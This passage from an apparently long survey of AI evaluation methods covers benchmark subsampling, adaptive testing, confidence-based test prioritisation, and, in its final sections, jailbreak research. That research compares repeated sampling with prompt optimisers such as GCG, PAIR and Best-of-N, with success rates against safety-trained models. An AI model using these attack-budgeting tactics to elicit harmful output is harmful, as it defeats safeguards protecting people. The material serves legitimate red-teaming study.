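| Adaptive testing, one ability | 6.46 | 2.92 | 1.37 | 0.79 |
| Adaptive testing, several abilities | 2.81 | 1.97 | 1.03 | 0.58 |

(The figures for the subset and for clustering include a correction based on item response theory.)

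Multidimensional adaptive testing was the best method overall. With 100 questions, it was about as accurate as random sampling with 180. Being adaptive was not enough to beat random sampling, however. The version that modelled only one ability was worse than random sampling at every size up to 75 questions and almost identical to it at 100, probably because a single number describes this agent poorly and early answers therefore led the method to select the wrong questions.

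Clustering did well with small samples but did worse than random sampling once samples reached 200 questions. She and Lin suggest two reasons why it did worse here than in earlier work. Versions of one agent show fewer distinct patterns of results than a varied collection of models, which makes the groups less reliable. The samples were also a much larger share of the benchmark, so random sampling was already fairly accurate. A hundred questions are 19% of Meta's 519 but less than 1% of MMLU's roughly 14,000.

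Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. When She and Lin rebuilt the 100-question stratified subset from ten different periods of past runs, its error varied between 2.04 and 2.97 points, and longer histories did not consistently reduce it. The gap between 2.65 and 2.92 is therefore weak evidence about whether stratification is better than one-dimensional adaptive testing. Multidimensional testing had an error of 1.97 points, lower than all ten results.

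She and Lin also tried reusing old verdicts. They skipped questions that had nearly always passed or nearly always failed in the past week, and assumed the usual result. This one-cue rule had an error of 1.54 points even when it ran 69% of the questions, compared with 0.93 points for a random sample of 67%. Yet it ranked the versions very well, with a correlation of 0.996 when it ran 79% of the questions. This is probably because the outdated verdicts moved most versions' scores in the same direction.

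### Why Meta deployed the simpler method

The team adopted the stratified subset, even though multidimensional adaptive testing was more accurate. The subset needs about 150 questions to match the accuracy of 100 adaptive ones, but developers know the workload beforehand and can run all the questions at once. An adaptive test has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question. If each question took five minutes and the system could run 20 at a time, 150 fixed questions would take 40 minutes, while 100 adaptive questions would take more than eight hours. Asking adaptive questions in batches would shorten this but give the method less feedback.

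Using the same questions every time also makes versions easier to compare. Suppose two versions each pass about 80% of questions and get different results on 10% of them. The standard error of the difference between their scores is 5.7 points if each version gets its own random sample of 100 questions, but 3.2 points if both get the same 100. Developers can also see which questions a new version began to fail, which is difficult when an adaptive test gives each version different questions.

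She and Lin also applied the subset, unchanged, to 299 runs of agents from five other families, with different tools and models. Its error was lower than random sampling's at 11 of 12 sample sizes, although not for every family at every size. With 200 questions, its error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random sampling. Setting it up also required few runs. A 200-question subset based on 14 runs from a single day had an error of 1.41 points, compared with 1.40 for one based on four weeks of runs.

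These results come from one organisation and one benchmark, during a period when the agent changed little. She and Lin did not test whether adaptive testing also transfers to other agents, and they advise refitting the subset after any major change. They did not measure how often a partial test misses a drop in quality that the full benchmark would reveal. That miss rate may matter more to a developer than the average error.

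### Adaptive selection with statistical guarantees

An evaluator can get some of the benefit of optimisation without trusting the model behind it. They can choose questions at random, with known but unequal probabilities, and then weight each result by one divided by its question's probability of selection. For example, a question with a 1 in 20 chance of selection represents 20 questions, so its result is given a weight of 20.

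Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the evaluator suspects that most failures are among 100 hard ones. The evaluator tests each hard question with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/20, for about 95 tests. If the system fails 20 of the hard questions tested and one of the others, the estimated number of failures is 20 × 2 + 1 × 20 = 60, or 6% of the benchmark. The raw failure rate in the sample is about 22%.

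The weighted estimate is correct on average even if the evaluator's suspicion is wrong. A wrong suspicion makes it less precise, because a second failure among the ordinary questions would have raised the estimate from 6% to 8%. The estimate is correct on average only if every question has some chance of being selected. Standard adaptive testing always picks the most informative question, so many questions have no chance of selection, and weighting cannot correct for that.

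The evaluator can combine this with predictions from old models. The estimate is the average prediction over the whole benchmark, plus a weighted average of the errors that the tests reveal in those predictions. Accurate predictions narrow the margin of error, while poor ones widen it without biasing the result. Ling and colleagues list a method of this kind by Wu and colleagues (2026), which focuses testing on the questions where its predictions are most uncertain and then corrects the estimate. This addresses the main problem found in the replay with stronger models, where the methods failed because nothing corrected their predictions.

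### Choosing which prompts to run again

The methods described so far treat a model's result on each question as fixed. Most chat models' answers vary between runs, so an evaluator may need to spend much of the budget on repeating questions. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose which prompts to repeat. In one test, an agent passed 17 of 27 web-search questions in a single run. After repeated runs, the most likely number of questions it would pass more than 90% of the time was six.

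Their method keeps a probability distribution for each prompt's pass rate and runs the prompt with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the final count. For example, suppose the evaluator wants to count the prompts with a pass rate above 90% and starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely. A prompt that has passed three times out of three has a 34% chance of being above the threshold (1 − 0.9⁴), while one that has passed once in three runs has less than a 0.4% chance. Running the first prompt again is therefore much more likely to change the count, but an even split would run both equally often.

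On two sets of agent tasks, this approach needed 43–44% fewer runs than an even split, and on a comparison of two chat models it needed less than half as many. It saved nothing on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, when the evaluator wanted to count the requests that the model refused more than 95% of the time. The model refused nearly every request almost every time, so almost every request needed many runs to confirm that its refusal rate was above 95%. With thresholds of 80% or lower, the approach saved 54–84% of the runs on the same benchmark.

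The largest savings came from an experiment with two AI judges that rated answers from 1 to 5. Kher and colleagues simulated the ratings from each judge's probabilities, so they knew the true values. Adaptive selection matched the even split's final accuracy with 81–88% less budget, and its 90% intervals contained the true value in 98–100% of runs.

That version of the method made no assumption about how the ratings were distributed. Kher and colleagues also tried a statistical model in which the ratings for each answer cluster around a single point on the scale. One judge's ratings did not fit this model, because for some answers they could be either very high or very low. With that judge, the nominal 90% intervals contained the true value in only 13–23% of runs. Adaptive selection made the problem worse by concentrating on the uncertain answers, where the assumption was most wrong, so the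 intervals narrowed quickly around a false value. An evaluator who wants the large savings should first check the statistical model against a sample of repeated results, including some from prompts that the method would not have chosen.

### Tuning a system on the questions that score it

Repeatedly using a small fixed sample to choose between versions of a system can also inflate the winner's score. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts for its assistant on the same 100 questions and keeps the one with the highest score. If all 20 have a true pass rate of 70% and their errors are independent, the winner will score about 79% on average. With 1,000 questions, it would score about 73%. The bias is smaller, but doesn't disappear, if the prompts tend to pass the same questions.

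Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse. They point out that the winner's score shows which candidate looked best on one sample, whereas a developer wants to know how well the tuned system will do on new tasks. Their method, SIREN, fixes a shortlist of candidates after tuning, then repeatedly splits a set of questions not used in tuning into two parts. It uses one part to decide how much weight each candidate gets and the other to calculate the score. Averaging over many splits reduces the influence of any single one, and the margin of error allows for uncertainty in both the selection and the scoring.

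In tuning experiments on MMLU-Pro with 11 open models, reporting the winning prompt's score could overstate performance and change the conclusion about whether tuning had improved on the default prompt. SIREN's guarantees cover only the fixed shortlist of prompts, and its score is for a rule that picks among them with certain probabilities. A team that has already chosen one prompt can test it on fresh questions instead.

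A 100-question subset that estimates the full score well at first will therefore become less representative if developers keep choosing changes that raise the score on those questions. She and Lin recommend running the full benchmark from time to time and comparing the results, which would reveal this drift. The team would still need new questions to detect overfitting to the full benchmark.

### Limits of using the full score as the standard

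A replay treats the full benchmark score as the truth. The error that matters to users has another part:

estimate − performance in use = (estimate − full score) + (full score − performance in use).

Replay measures only the first bracket. In the earlier example with general and medical questions, an outdated mix of uses caused an error of 3.6 points. That is larger than the average error from randomly sampling 100 questions in the Meta study, and choosing better questions from the same benchmark would not have reduced it.

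Faults in the benchmark have a similar effect. Ling and colleagues distinguish compression, which tries to reproduce the original score with fewer questions, from repair, which removes bad questions, such as those a model can answer from the wording of the options. A repaired benchmark ought to give different scores, but a replay would count the difference as an error. They also found no share of questions that is always safe to remove, because the number needed depends on the benchmark, the models and the size of the difference that matters.

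Replay is even less informative about new kinds of failure. The methods use old models' results to estimate how useful each question is, and a question that every old model passed provides no information about how those models differ. Suppose a benchmark of 500 questions includes five about children's doses, which all the old models answered correctly, and an update makes the assistant fail all five. A random sample of 100 questions has a 67% chance of including at least one of them. If an adaptive test puts the assistant's chance of passing each one at 99%, each has about 4% of the maximum information value, and the test might never include any. Omitting all five would change the estimated score by only one point, so the adaptive test would still appear accurate in the replay.

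## Experiments on ranking test inputs by a model's confidence

A replay needs a correct answer for every question, but a team with thousands of logged requests usually doesn't have these answers. It can run the model on all of the requests, but someone still has to check each output. Image recognition has the same problem. Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* that labelling an input (giving its correct answer) typically costs much more than collecting it. People have to do the labelling, because a program that could do it reliably would make the neural network unnecessary. The aim of test prioritisation is to order the inputs so that the first few hundred labels reveal as many of the model's errors as possible.

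Researchers score an ordering by its average percentage of faults detected (APFD). If M of the N inputs fail, at positions T₁ to Tₘ in the order, then

APFD = 1 − (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₘ)/(N × M) + 1/(2N).

Suppose two of ten inputs fail, and an ordering puts them first and third. Its APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 85%. A random order scores 50% on average. A perfect order scores 100% minus half the failure rate, which is 90% here but 82.5% if 35% of the inputs fail. Scores are therefore hard to compare between data sets with different failure rates. Within one data set, each extra percentage point means failures appear earlier by an average of 1% of the list, or 100 places in a list of 10,000.

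### Coverage, surprise and uncertainty

Neuron coverage adapts a practice from software testing, where engineers measure how much of a program's code their tests run. In the simplest version, an input covers a neuron if it raises the neuron's activation (its numerical output) above a threshold. The tester starts with the inputs that cover the most neurons, or the most neurons that no earlier input has covered.

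Surprise adequacy measures how far an input's activations are from those of the training data. Suppose a network labels a picture "cat". One version of the measure divides the distance from this picture to the nearest training picture of a cat by the distance from that training picture to the nearest one of anything else. Distances of 6 and 4 give a surprise of 1.5, while distances of 2 and 4 give 0.5. The tester starts with the most surprising inputs.

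Uncertainty cues need only the probabilities that a classifier gives to each class. *DeepGini* (2019) introduced a score equal to 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. An input with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a score of 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. An input with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has a score of 0.50, so the tester would label it first.

Other cues are simpler still, such as 1 minus the largest probability, or the margin between the two largest. Ranking by any of these, or by DeepGini, is a one-cue rule. They all give the same order when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are three. For example, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) have the smallest possible margin, but (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) have a higher DeepGini score, 0.66 against 0.50.

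### The 2022 replication

The original DeepGini experiments included adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, argued that this gave DeepGini an unfair advantage. Many attacks change an image only until a wrong class scores slightly higher than the correct one, so the network's confidence in its prediction is low.

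They therefore repeated the comparison with more natural corruptions, such as blur, noise, typing errors and bad autocorrections. They used four data sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and film reviews (IMDb). For each, they trained 100 networks and compared 39 ways of ordering both the normal test set and a larger set that included corrupted inputs. The table shows some of the results.

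| Method | Lowest and highest APFD | Time to order the digits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 68.9–98.2% | 1 second |
| 1 minus the largest probability | 68.8–98.2% | 1 second |
| Repeated runs with random neurons switched off | 56.6–97.4% | 221 seconds |
| Surprise, by distance | 57.9–92.5% | 1,060 seconds |
| Neuron coverage, activation above the training range | 49.7–70.4% | 37 seconds |
| Neuron coverage, simple threshold | 26.5–48.6% | 11 seconds |

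(The third method was not run on CIFAR-10.)

DeepGini beat every coverage and surprise measure in the table on all eight test sets. Its lowest score, 68.9%, was for corrupted photographs. The networks misclassified about 35% of these, so even a perfect ranking would have scored about 82%. The simplest form of neuron coverage always scored worse than a random ranking.

DeepGini's results did not differ significantly from those of a simpler cue, 1 minus the largest probability. Running the network 200 times with random neurons switched off has a better theoretical basis as a measure of uncertainty. It raised the score on corrupted digits from 87.8% to 90.6%, but scored 12 points lower than DeepGini on corrupted reviews.

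The distance measure took 18 minutes and produced a worse order. The order matters more than the running time, because an evaluator about to pay people for days of labelling could easily wait 18 minutes for a better one.

### Adding atypicality to ambiguity

A low-confidence cue mainly finds inputs that fall between two classes, and it can miss an input that resembles nothing in the training data. For example, a clothing classifier shown a teapot might confidently label it a bag because every other class fits even less well.

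Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, try to catch both kinds of error. Their method compares an input's activations in the network's second-to-last layer with those of the training examples. The ambiguity score is the estimated probability of the runner-up class divided by that of the predicted class. The atypicality score is high when few training examples of the predicted class are nearby. The method rescales both scores to between 0 and 1 and usually gives ambiguity 80% of the weight.

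The study compared this method with 23 earlier techniques on four image data sets and two text data sets, each in normal, corrupted and adversarial versions. The method came first at ordering a whole test set in 14 of the 18 cases and second in the other four. The table shows separate average scores for this method and DeepGini over groups of these cases.

| Test inputs | DeepGini | Ambiguity and atypicality |
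|---|---|---|
| Normal, all six data sets | 85.4% | 87.7% |
| Corrupted, all six data sets | 75.4% | 76.9% |
| Adversarial, three sets of small images | 50.5% | 62.7% |
| Adversarial, larger images and text | 80.9% | 82.1% |

The average relative improvement over DeepGini was 5.9%, but about two-thirds of that came from the three sets of adversarial small images. DeepGini was no better than random on those sets, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that adversarial examples inflate its results. The type of attack probably explains the difference. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves confidence low, while one that keeps going can make the network confident in the wrong class.

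The table doesn't isolate the effect of atypicality, because the new method also measures ambiguity differently from DeepGini. When Li and colleagues varied the weights on ambiguity and atypicality, a mixture usually did better than either score alone. They gave atypicality a weight of 20% on five data sets and only 1% on the sixth, which had 100 classes and few examples of each. Atypicality is therefore useful as an addition to ambiguity but would be a poor replacement for it.

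The new method took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes, while DeepGini took less than a tenth of a second. It also needs the training data and the network's internal activations, which outside evaluators rarely have. For a team that has both and expects adversarial inputs, the extra work is probably worthwhile. On normal inputs, its gain of 2.4 points moves failures up about 240 places in a list of 10,000. The other recent methods in the comparison, some of which took more than an hour, showed no consistent advantage over the quick confidence measures.

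### When confidence is a poor cue

Ranking inputs from least to most confident puts the model's high-confidence errors at the end of the list, where nobody may check them. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, 8,000 of them with high confidence, and 100 of those 8,000 are wrong. A team that labels the 1,000 least confident answers will find none of these 100 errors. If it instead labels the 800 least confident answers and a random 200 of the high-confidence ones, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one. The random sample also shows whether high-confidence errors are common enough to justify ranking by something other than confidence.

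Distribution shift makes confident errors more likely. A classifier's probabilities must add up to 1, so it has to divide them among the classes it was trained on even when none is right. Byun and colleagues give an example in which a network could label a doctored picture of an ostrich as a panda with 99% confidence.

A poorly calibrated model, whose stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy, can still rank its errors well. If a model is 99% confident when right and 95% confident when wrong, it is badly calibrated, but sorting its answers from least to most confident still puts every error first. A fixed rule such as "check everything below 90%" would miss every error.

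Calibrating a model's confidence scores does not necessarily make them more informative. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, adjusted the confidence scores of CodeLlama, a model that writes programs, to match how often its programs passed their tests. This cut the mean squared error of the predictions from 0.459 to 0.248. But predicting the average pass rate for every program would have done almost exactly as well, so the adjusted scores were of very little use for identifying which programs would fail.

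A model update can even reverse the relationship between confidence and correctness. Failing programs tended to have higher confidence than passing ones in the base version of DeepSeek-Coder, another code-writing model, but slightly lower confidence after the model was trained to follow instructions. A team that ranks answers by confidence should therefore recheck the relationship on a small labelled sample after each update.

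### From image classifiers to language models

The results carry over best when a language model has to choose from a fixed set of answers. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Fault Detection for Large Language Models*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two open models to give probabilities for tasks such as sorting news articles. They measured the failures found as a share of the maximum possible for each labelling budget. On the four tasks for the open models, ranking by the margin averaged 0.76, TestRank 0.64 and a random order 0.59. TestRank trains a neural network to predict failures and can't be used on closed models.

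The margin's advantage was large for film reviews but almost zero for classifying programming problems. Models also often repeated the same few confidence values, and a cue can't order inputs that share a value. When GPT-3.5 judged whether two pieces of code did the same thing, its answers fell into only four narrow ranges of confidence. Averaging the probabilities over ten altered versions of each prompt improved the largest-probability cue from 0.70 to 0.76, but it barely changed the margin's score and required ten times as many queries.

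*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026), a larger and more recent study, also supports using the cue for classification. It tested 17 language models that other developers had trained to classify code. The table shows how many failures 200 labels typically revealed. The last two columns show results for the same adaptive sampling method guided by different cues.

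| Task | Random sample | Guided by low confidence | Guided by distance from training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding code that does the same thing | 41 | 76 | 88 |
| Finding code that will be hard to maintain | 80 | 102 | 119 |
| Finding security flaws | 77 | 95 | 75 |

Ranking inputs by their distance from the training data found more failures than ranking by confidence on two tasks, but slightly fewer than random selection on the third. Ranking by confidence beat random selection on all three. The failures found this way gave poor estimates of accuracy, even after a correction for the uneven sampling. The typical error was between 5.6 and 8.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 to 3.4 for a random sample. Dividing the inputs into groups by confidence score and sampling at random within each group reduced the error to between 1.9 and 3.1 points.

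Neuron coverage has done no better on language models than on image classifiers. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) added text with harmless typing errors to a test set, and also text with similar changes that made the model give a wrong answer. The second kind raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the first. Coverage usually rose with the variety of the inputs, so it may help a team check that a test set is broad, but it is a poor guide to which inputs the model will get wrong.

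Confidence predicts failures much less accurately when the model writes a long answer. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested 17 uncertainty scores on four open models that write programs. They measured how often each score ranked a randomly chosen failing program as riskier than a randomly chosen passing one, where guessing would achieve 50%. The best score for each combination of model and benchmark reached only 60–70%, and no score was consistently the best. DeepGini's results in the 2022 replication convert to roughly 74–99% on the same scale.

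One reason is that a language model's probabilities describe how predictable each word or symbol is, while a program's correctness depends on what the whole program does. In one example, the task required comparing every pair of numbers in a list. The model wrote an incorrect program that compared only neighbouring numbers with about the same confidence as a correct one. On a harder benchmark, 6.5% and 8.2% of the programs from two of the models passed, but none of the 10% in which each model was most confident did.

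These four models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the strongest current systems. The difficulty could be even greater for harmful requests, because a model that complies with one may be confident in its output.

Ranking by confidence also saves labelling but not queries, because the model has to answer an input before its confidence is known. A team limited to 3,000 queries can use confidence to decide which of the 3,000 answers people should check first. To choose which 3,000 inputs to run, the team would need a cue available beforehand, such as the topic or an older model's results.

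## Experiments comparing repeated sampling with prompt optimisation

A red-teamer can use two methods to find out whether an assistant will ever comply with a particular harmful request. In repeated sampling, a simple strategy, the red-teamer sends the same request many times and checks every reply, because an assistant that refuses 99 times may comply on the hundredth. In prompt optimisation, an algorithm uses feedback from the model to improve one prompt step by step, and traditionally requests only one reply to the final prompt.

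Some methods send many different prompts without learning from the replies. Best-of-N, which Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and samples one answer to each. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Best-of-N and the optimising attack GCG on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Best-of-N succeeded on 88.7% of requests with GPT-4o and 78.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while GCG succeeded on 12.5% and 3.0%. Random variation did far better than optimisation here, but the comparison was as uneven as the one between Generation Exploitation and GCG, since Best-of-N could try thousands of times.

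### Dividing one budget

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, treat the two strategies as competing uses of one computing budget. An attack has T steps. At each step t, the attacker can pay to improve the prompt and can then draw nₜ answers from the current version. The total must stay within the budget B:

sum over all steps of (cost of the improvement + nₜ × cost of an answer) ≤ B.

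The attack's result is the most harmful answer found at any step. GCG uses less than 0.01% of its computation to generate its single answer at the end. Best-of-N generates one answer at every step and changes the prompt randomly instead of optimising it.

The study covered five optimising methods. The last column of the table gives the computation for one optimisation step, measured in sampled answers of 256 tokens (roughly 200 words).

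| Method | How it changes the prompt | Feedback it uses | Cost of one step, in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second language model rewrites it | The target's last reply | 35 |
| BEAST | Extends several candidates and keeps the most promising | The target's probabilities for a compliant reply | 45 |
| GCG | Tries hundreds of small edits to an added string | The same probabilities, and gradients showing which edits might raise them | 92 |
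| AutoDAN | Recombines and rewords a population of prompts | The target's probabilities for a compliant reply | 322 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | Edits an added string, like GCG | A judge's scores for sampled answers | 392 |

(The study's appendix implies slightly different ratios, such as 26 for PAIR, but they are of the same order.)

At these rates, 250 steps of GCG use as much computation as 23,000 answers. Sampling many answers to one prompt also takes less computation than sampling one answer to each of many prompts, because the model processes the prompt only once. With 50 answers, the saving is about 45% for GCG's prompts on one of the models.

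Whether optimisation is worth this much compute depends on how rarely the model complies without it. In a hypothetical example, 100 steps of GCG make a harmful answer 50 times as likely. The table shows the average compute needed to find the first harmful answer, again measured in answers.

| Chance of a harmful answer to the plain request | Sampling only | 100 steps, then sampling |
|---|---|---|
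| 1 in 100 | 100 | 9,202 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,220 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 11,200 |

The two strategies break even at about 1 in 9,400. Böhme and Paul analysed the same trade-off between effectiveness and effort per test for ordinary software. Red-teamers rarely know the initial chance or the improvement beforehand, so they have to estimate both through experiments.

### Results on four open models

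Beyer and colleagues ran the five methods on 100 HarmBench requests against four open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B had no extra protection. The other two were a Llama 3 model with Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains the model to resist attacks, and a "deeply aligned" Llama 2, trained to return to refusing even after it has begun to comply. The researchers saved the prompt from every step and sampled many answers to it, so they could simulate different ways of dividing the budget. A judge model scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.5 counted as successes.

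Moving computation from optimisation to sampling raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same total computation, or matched the original success rate with as little as a hundredth of the computation. Drawing 100–200 answers instead of one matched the original rate with the least computation. For higher success rates, the best number of answers was usually close to the maximum tested, 500. It made little difference whether the answers were drawn all at the end, evenly throughout or in the last few steps. The gains were smaller for PAIR, which already draws an answer at every step.

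Each cell in the next table shows the success rate with one attempt, followed by Success@50, the share of requests for which at least one of 50 attempts succeeded.

| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 with Circuit Breakers | Deeply aligned Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 61% → 96% | 71% → 96% | 1% → 8% | 1% → 4% |
| BEAST | 9% → 27% | 21% → 52% | 1% → 3% | 0% → 4% |
| PAIR | 18% → 44% | 12% → 36% | 1% → 5% | 2% → 12% |
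| REINFORCE-GCG | 37% → 84% | 37% → 68% | 4% → 13% | 12% → 54% |
| GCG | 25% → 73% | 32% → 65% | 3% → 12% | 6% → 37% |

More answers also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. To check this, two people graded 400 answers that the judge had flagged as harmful. They agreed with the judge on 59% of those from single-answer attacks, and on 54% of those where the judge had flagged only one of many sampled answers. Correcting for these errors lowered GCG's success on Llama 3.1 from 32% to 25% with one answer, but only from 65% to 62% with 50, because most successful requests had several flagged answers. The correction treats the judge's errors as independent, but several flags are no stronger evidence than one if the judge misclassifies the same kind of harmless answer every time.

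### Why model rankings changed

With one answer per request, GCG's success rate was 25% on Gemma and 32% on Llama 3.1, so Gemma looked safer. With 50 answers per request, the rates were 73% and 65%, so Llama 3.1 looked safer. Beyer and colleagues attribute this reversal to Gemma's tendency to produce rare but severe failures.

The reversal is possible because Success@K depends on how risk is spread over the requests, as well as on the average. If a model gives a harmful answer to request i with probability pᵢ, then Success@K is the average over all requests of

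1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K.

A hypothetical model that always complies with 30 of 100 requests and always refuses the rest scores 30% for any number of answers per request. A second model that complies with every request 5% of the time scores 5% with one answer, overtakes the first model at seven, and reaches 92% at 50. A developer comparing these models on single answers would choose the second, which would be a poor choice if attackers can ask again.

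### Whether optimisation improved the prompts

A method that samples an answer at every step may succeed only because it gets many tries. To separate this effect from improvement in the prompts, Beyer and colleagues sampled 50 answers to the prompt from each step and compared its success rate with that of the first prompt. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently produced better prompts at later steps. Even for PAIR, a separate analysis found no meaningful change in how often the target model refused.

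AutoDAN had the highest success rates on the two unprotected models, but it started from hand-written prompts that already worked well on them. Its optimisation contributed little, so its scores mostly reflect the knowledge of the people who wrote those prompts. An evaluator could have got much the same benefit by sampling from the prompts directly.

When optimisation helped, it mainly stopped the model from refusing. Once a model had begun to comply, further optimisation steps seldom made its answers more harmful. This was true even of REINFORCE-GCG, which is meant to use a judge's harm scores to steer towards more harmful answers. The researchers could not explain why.

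### Where optimisation did better than sampling

The same study also has evidence that sampling alone is not enough. Beyer and colleagues designed a version of GCG for repeated sampling. It aims to make the model's first word less predictable instead of pushing the model towards one particular reply. On Llama 3.1, this version succeeded on 84% of requests with 50 answers per request. Sampling with the original requests succeeded on 46% with 50 answers and only 65% with 1,000.

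These budgets are equal only if the evaluator counts answers rather than computation. The optimised version took 250 steps, so it used roughly 23 times as much computation as the 1,000 plain answers. It reached 64% after only five steps, which together with the 50 answers used about as much computation as 510 plain answers. On this model, a few steps of optimisation worked about as well as extensive sampling, but the further gain to 84% took much more computation.

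Results from the other models show how much this depends on the target. The table reports results for the standard version of GCG, run for its full 250 steps. Its success rates differ from those in the earlier table, which compared models and probably matched them on computation. The ranges cover two settings for how randomly the model samples its words.

| Target | 1,000 plain answers | 250 steps of GCG, then 50 answers |
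|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 45–51% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61–71% | 79% |
| Llama 3 with Circuit Breakers | 9–13% | 11% |
| Deeply aligned Llama 2 | 9% | 52% |

The last row favours optimisation most. Going from 100 to 1,000 plain answers raised the success rate on the deeply aligned model from 4–5% to only 9%. At that pace, even 23,000 answers would leave the rate far below optimisation's 52%, so optimisation would probably also do better with equal computation. Against Circuit Breakers, neither strategy succeeded often, although other attacks later did.

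### Sampling more varied answers

Most of the answers in a large random sample are near-identical refusals. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) presents a method meant to avoid generating them all in full. The method writes only the first 64 tokens of 1,024 answers. It then keeps the 256 that best combine fluency with difference from one another, extends them, selects again, and finishes only 64 or 16. The idea is that a varied set is more likely to contain a harmful answer, because harmful answers usually differ in meaning from refusals.

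The experiments tested the new method on four open models and four sets of 100 harmful requests. On average, its 16 finished answers included a harmful one for 83% of requests, compared with 45% for 16 ordinary samples. With 64 answers, the figures were 96% and 70%. Sampling all 1,024 answers in full also reached about 96%, but the new method took 8–29% as long in the cases measured.

Comparing 16 answers from each method exaggerates this method's advantage, because it ignores the computation used for unfinished answers. If every answer ran to the full 512 tokens, producing the 16 varied answers would take as many tokens as producing 184 ordinary ones. Plain sampling with 184 answers would have scored between 70% and 96%, so the methods may perform similarly at equal computation. Comparing equal numbers of answers is fairer if people have to grade them, since grading is then the main expense.

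The high success rates also depend on an accurate judge. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.3% of refusals would have a 95% chance of flagging at least one refusal in 1,024. However, there is some evidence that the method finds real and varied failures. When Hajra and colleagues retrained a model to avoid the harmful answers the method had found, the model's attack success rate fell from 75% to 24%. Retraining on failures from ordinary samples reduced it only to 36%.

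They also compared sampling with five prompt optimisers on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Sampling 16 ordinary answers per request succeeded on 49% of requests. GCG succeeded on 48% and the other optimisers on between 15% and 29%, and all five took much longer than sampling. But for GCG and two of the others, they drew only one answer to the final prompt. Drawing more answers to those prompts steadily raised the success rates, which supports Beyer and colleagues' case for combining sampling with prompt optimisation.

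Sampling did much worse on a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Drawing 64 answers per request produced a harmful one for 15% of requests, and drawing 1,024 did so for 56%. Adding one fixed phrase to every request raised the figure for 64 answers to 99%. With the phrase, a single answer per request was harmful for 64% of requests. Changing the prompt therefore helped far more than drawing 16 times as many answers. Earlier research had already shown that the phrase worked, so no algorithm had to search for it. When plain sampling fails, an evaluator can try a few such known changes before running an optimisation algorithm.

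### Many prompts without step-by-step refinement

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared three strategies by the computation each needed to succeed on half of 200 HarmBench requests. The simplest strategy randomly picked one of eight known disguises for the request on every try, and the other two were PAIR and GCG. The figures are in trillions of arithmetic operations per request.

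| Target | Random disguises | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 23 | 39 | 400 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | 52 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Tulu 3, final version | 26 | 72 | 504 |

Random choice was the most efficient way to reach a 50% success rate on every model tested directly, but it did not always have the highest success rate by the end. After ten tries on Qwen3 4B, PAIR had succeeded on 98% of requests and random choice on 86%. The study ran GCG for only ten steps instead of the usual hundreds, so the results show that GCG is a poor choice for a small budget, but not how well it would do with a large one.

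Hu and colleagues also generated many prompts instead of refining them one at a time. They had a language model write 1,000 prompts for each harmful request, collected ten trial answers to each prompt from two open models, and sent only the best 30 prompts to the real target. The method therefore still involves selection. It succeeded on 99.5% of HarmBench requests with GPT-4o and 96.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they report that it beat step-by-step refinement using the same amount of compute. It did much worse on GPT-5, with success rates of 14–23% at the two lowest reasoning settings and zero at the medium one. They suspect that separate safeguards blocked most of their prompts at the medium setting.

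Feedback became more useful when Hu and colleagues trained the prompt-writing model on its own successes and failures. In a broader test covering 14 kinds of harm, this training raised the average success rate against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 21% to 48%. After the target model had undergone two rounds of safety training, the success rate was 14% with the untrained prompt-writing model and 39% with the trained one, which learned from new results after each round. Training the prompt-writing model can therefore be worthwhile even when refining each prompt is not, especially if the evaluator will reuse it.

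### Conversations as repeated tries

A multi-turn attack spreads a harmful request over a conversation, often starting with harmless questions. Reported success rates are often much higher for these attacks than for single prompts, but each extra turn may also give the attacker an extra try. *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (Yang et al., 2025) examines this issue, and Beyer and colleagues cite it as similar to their own finding that much of the apparent benefit of refinement comes from sampling.

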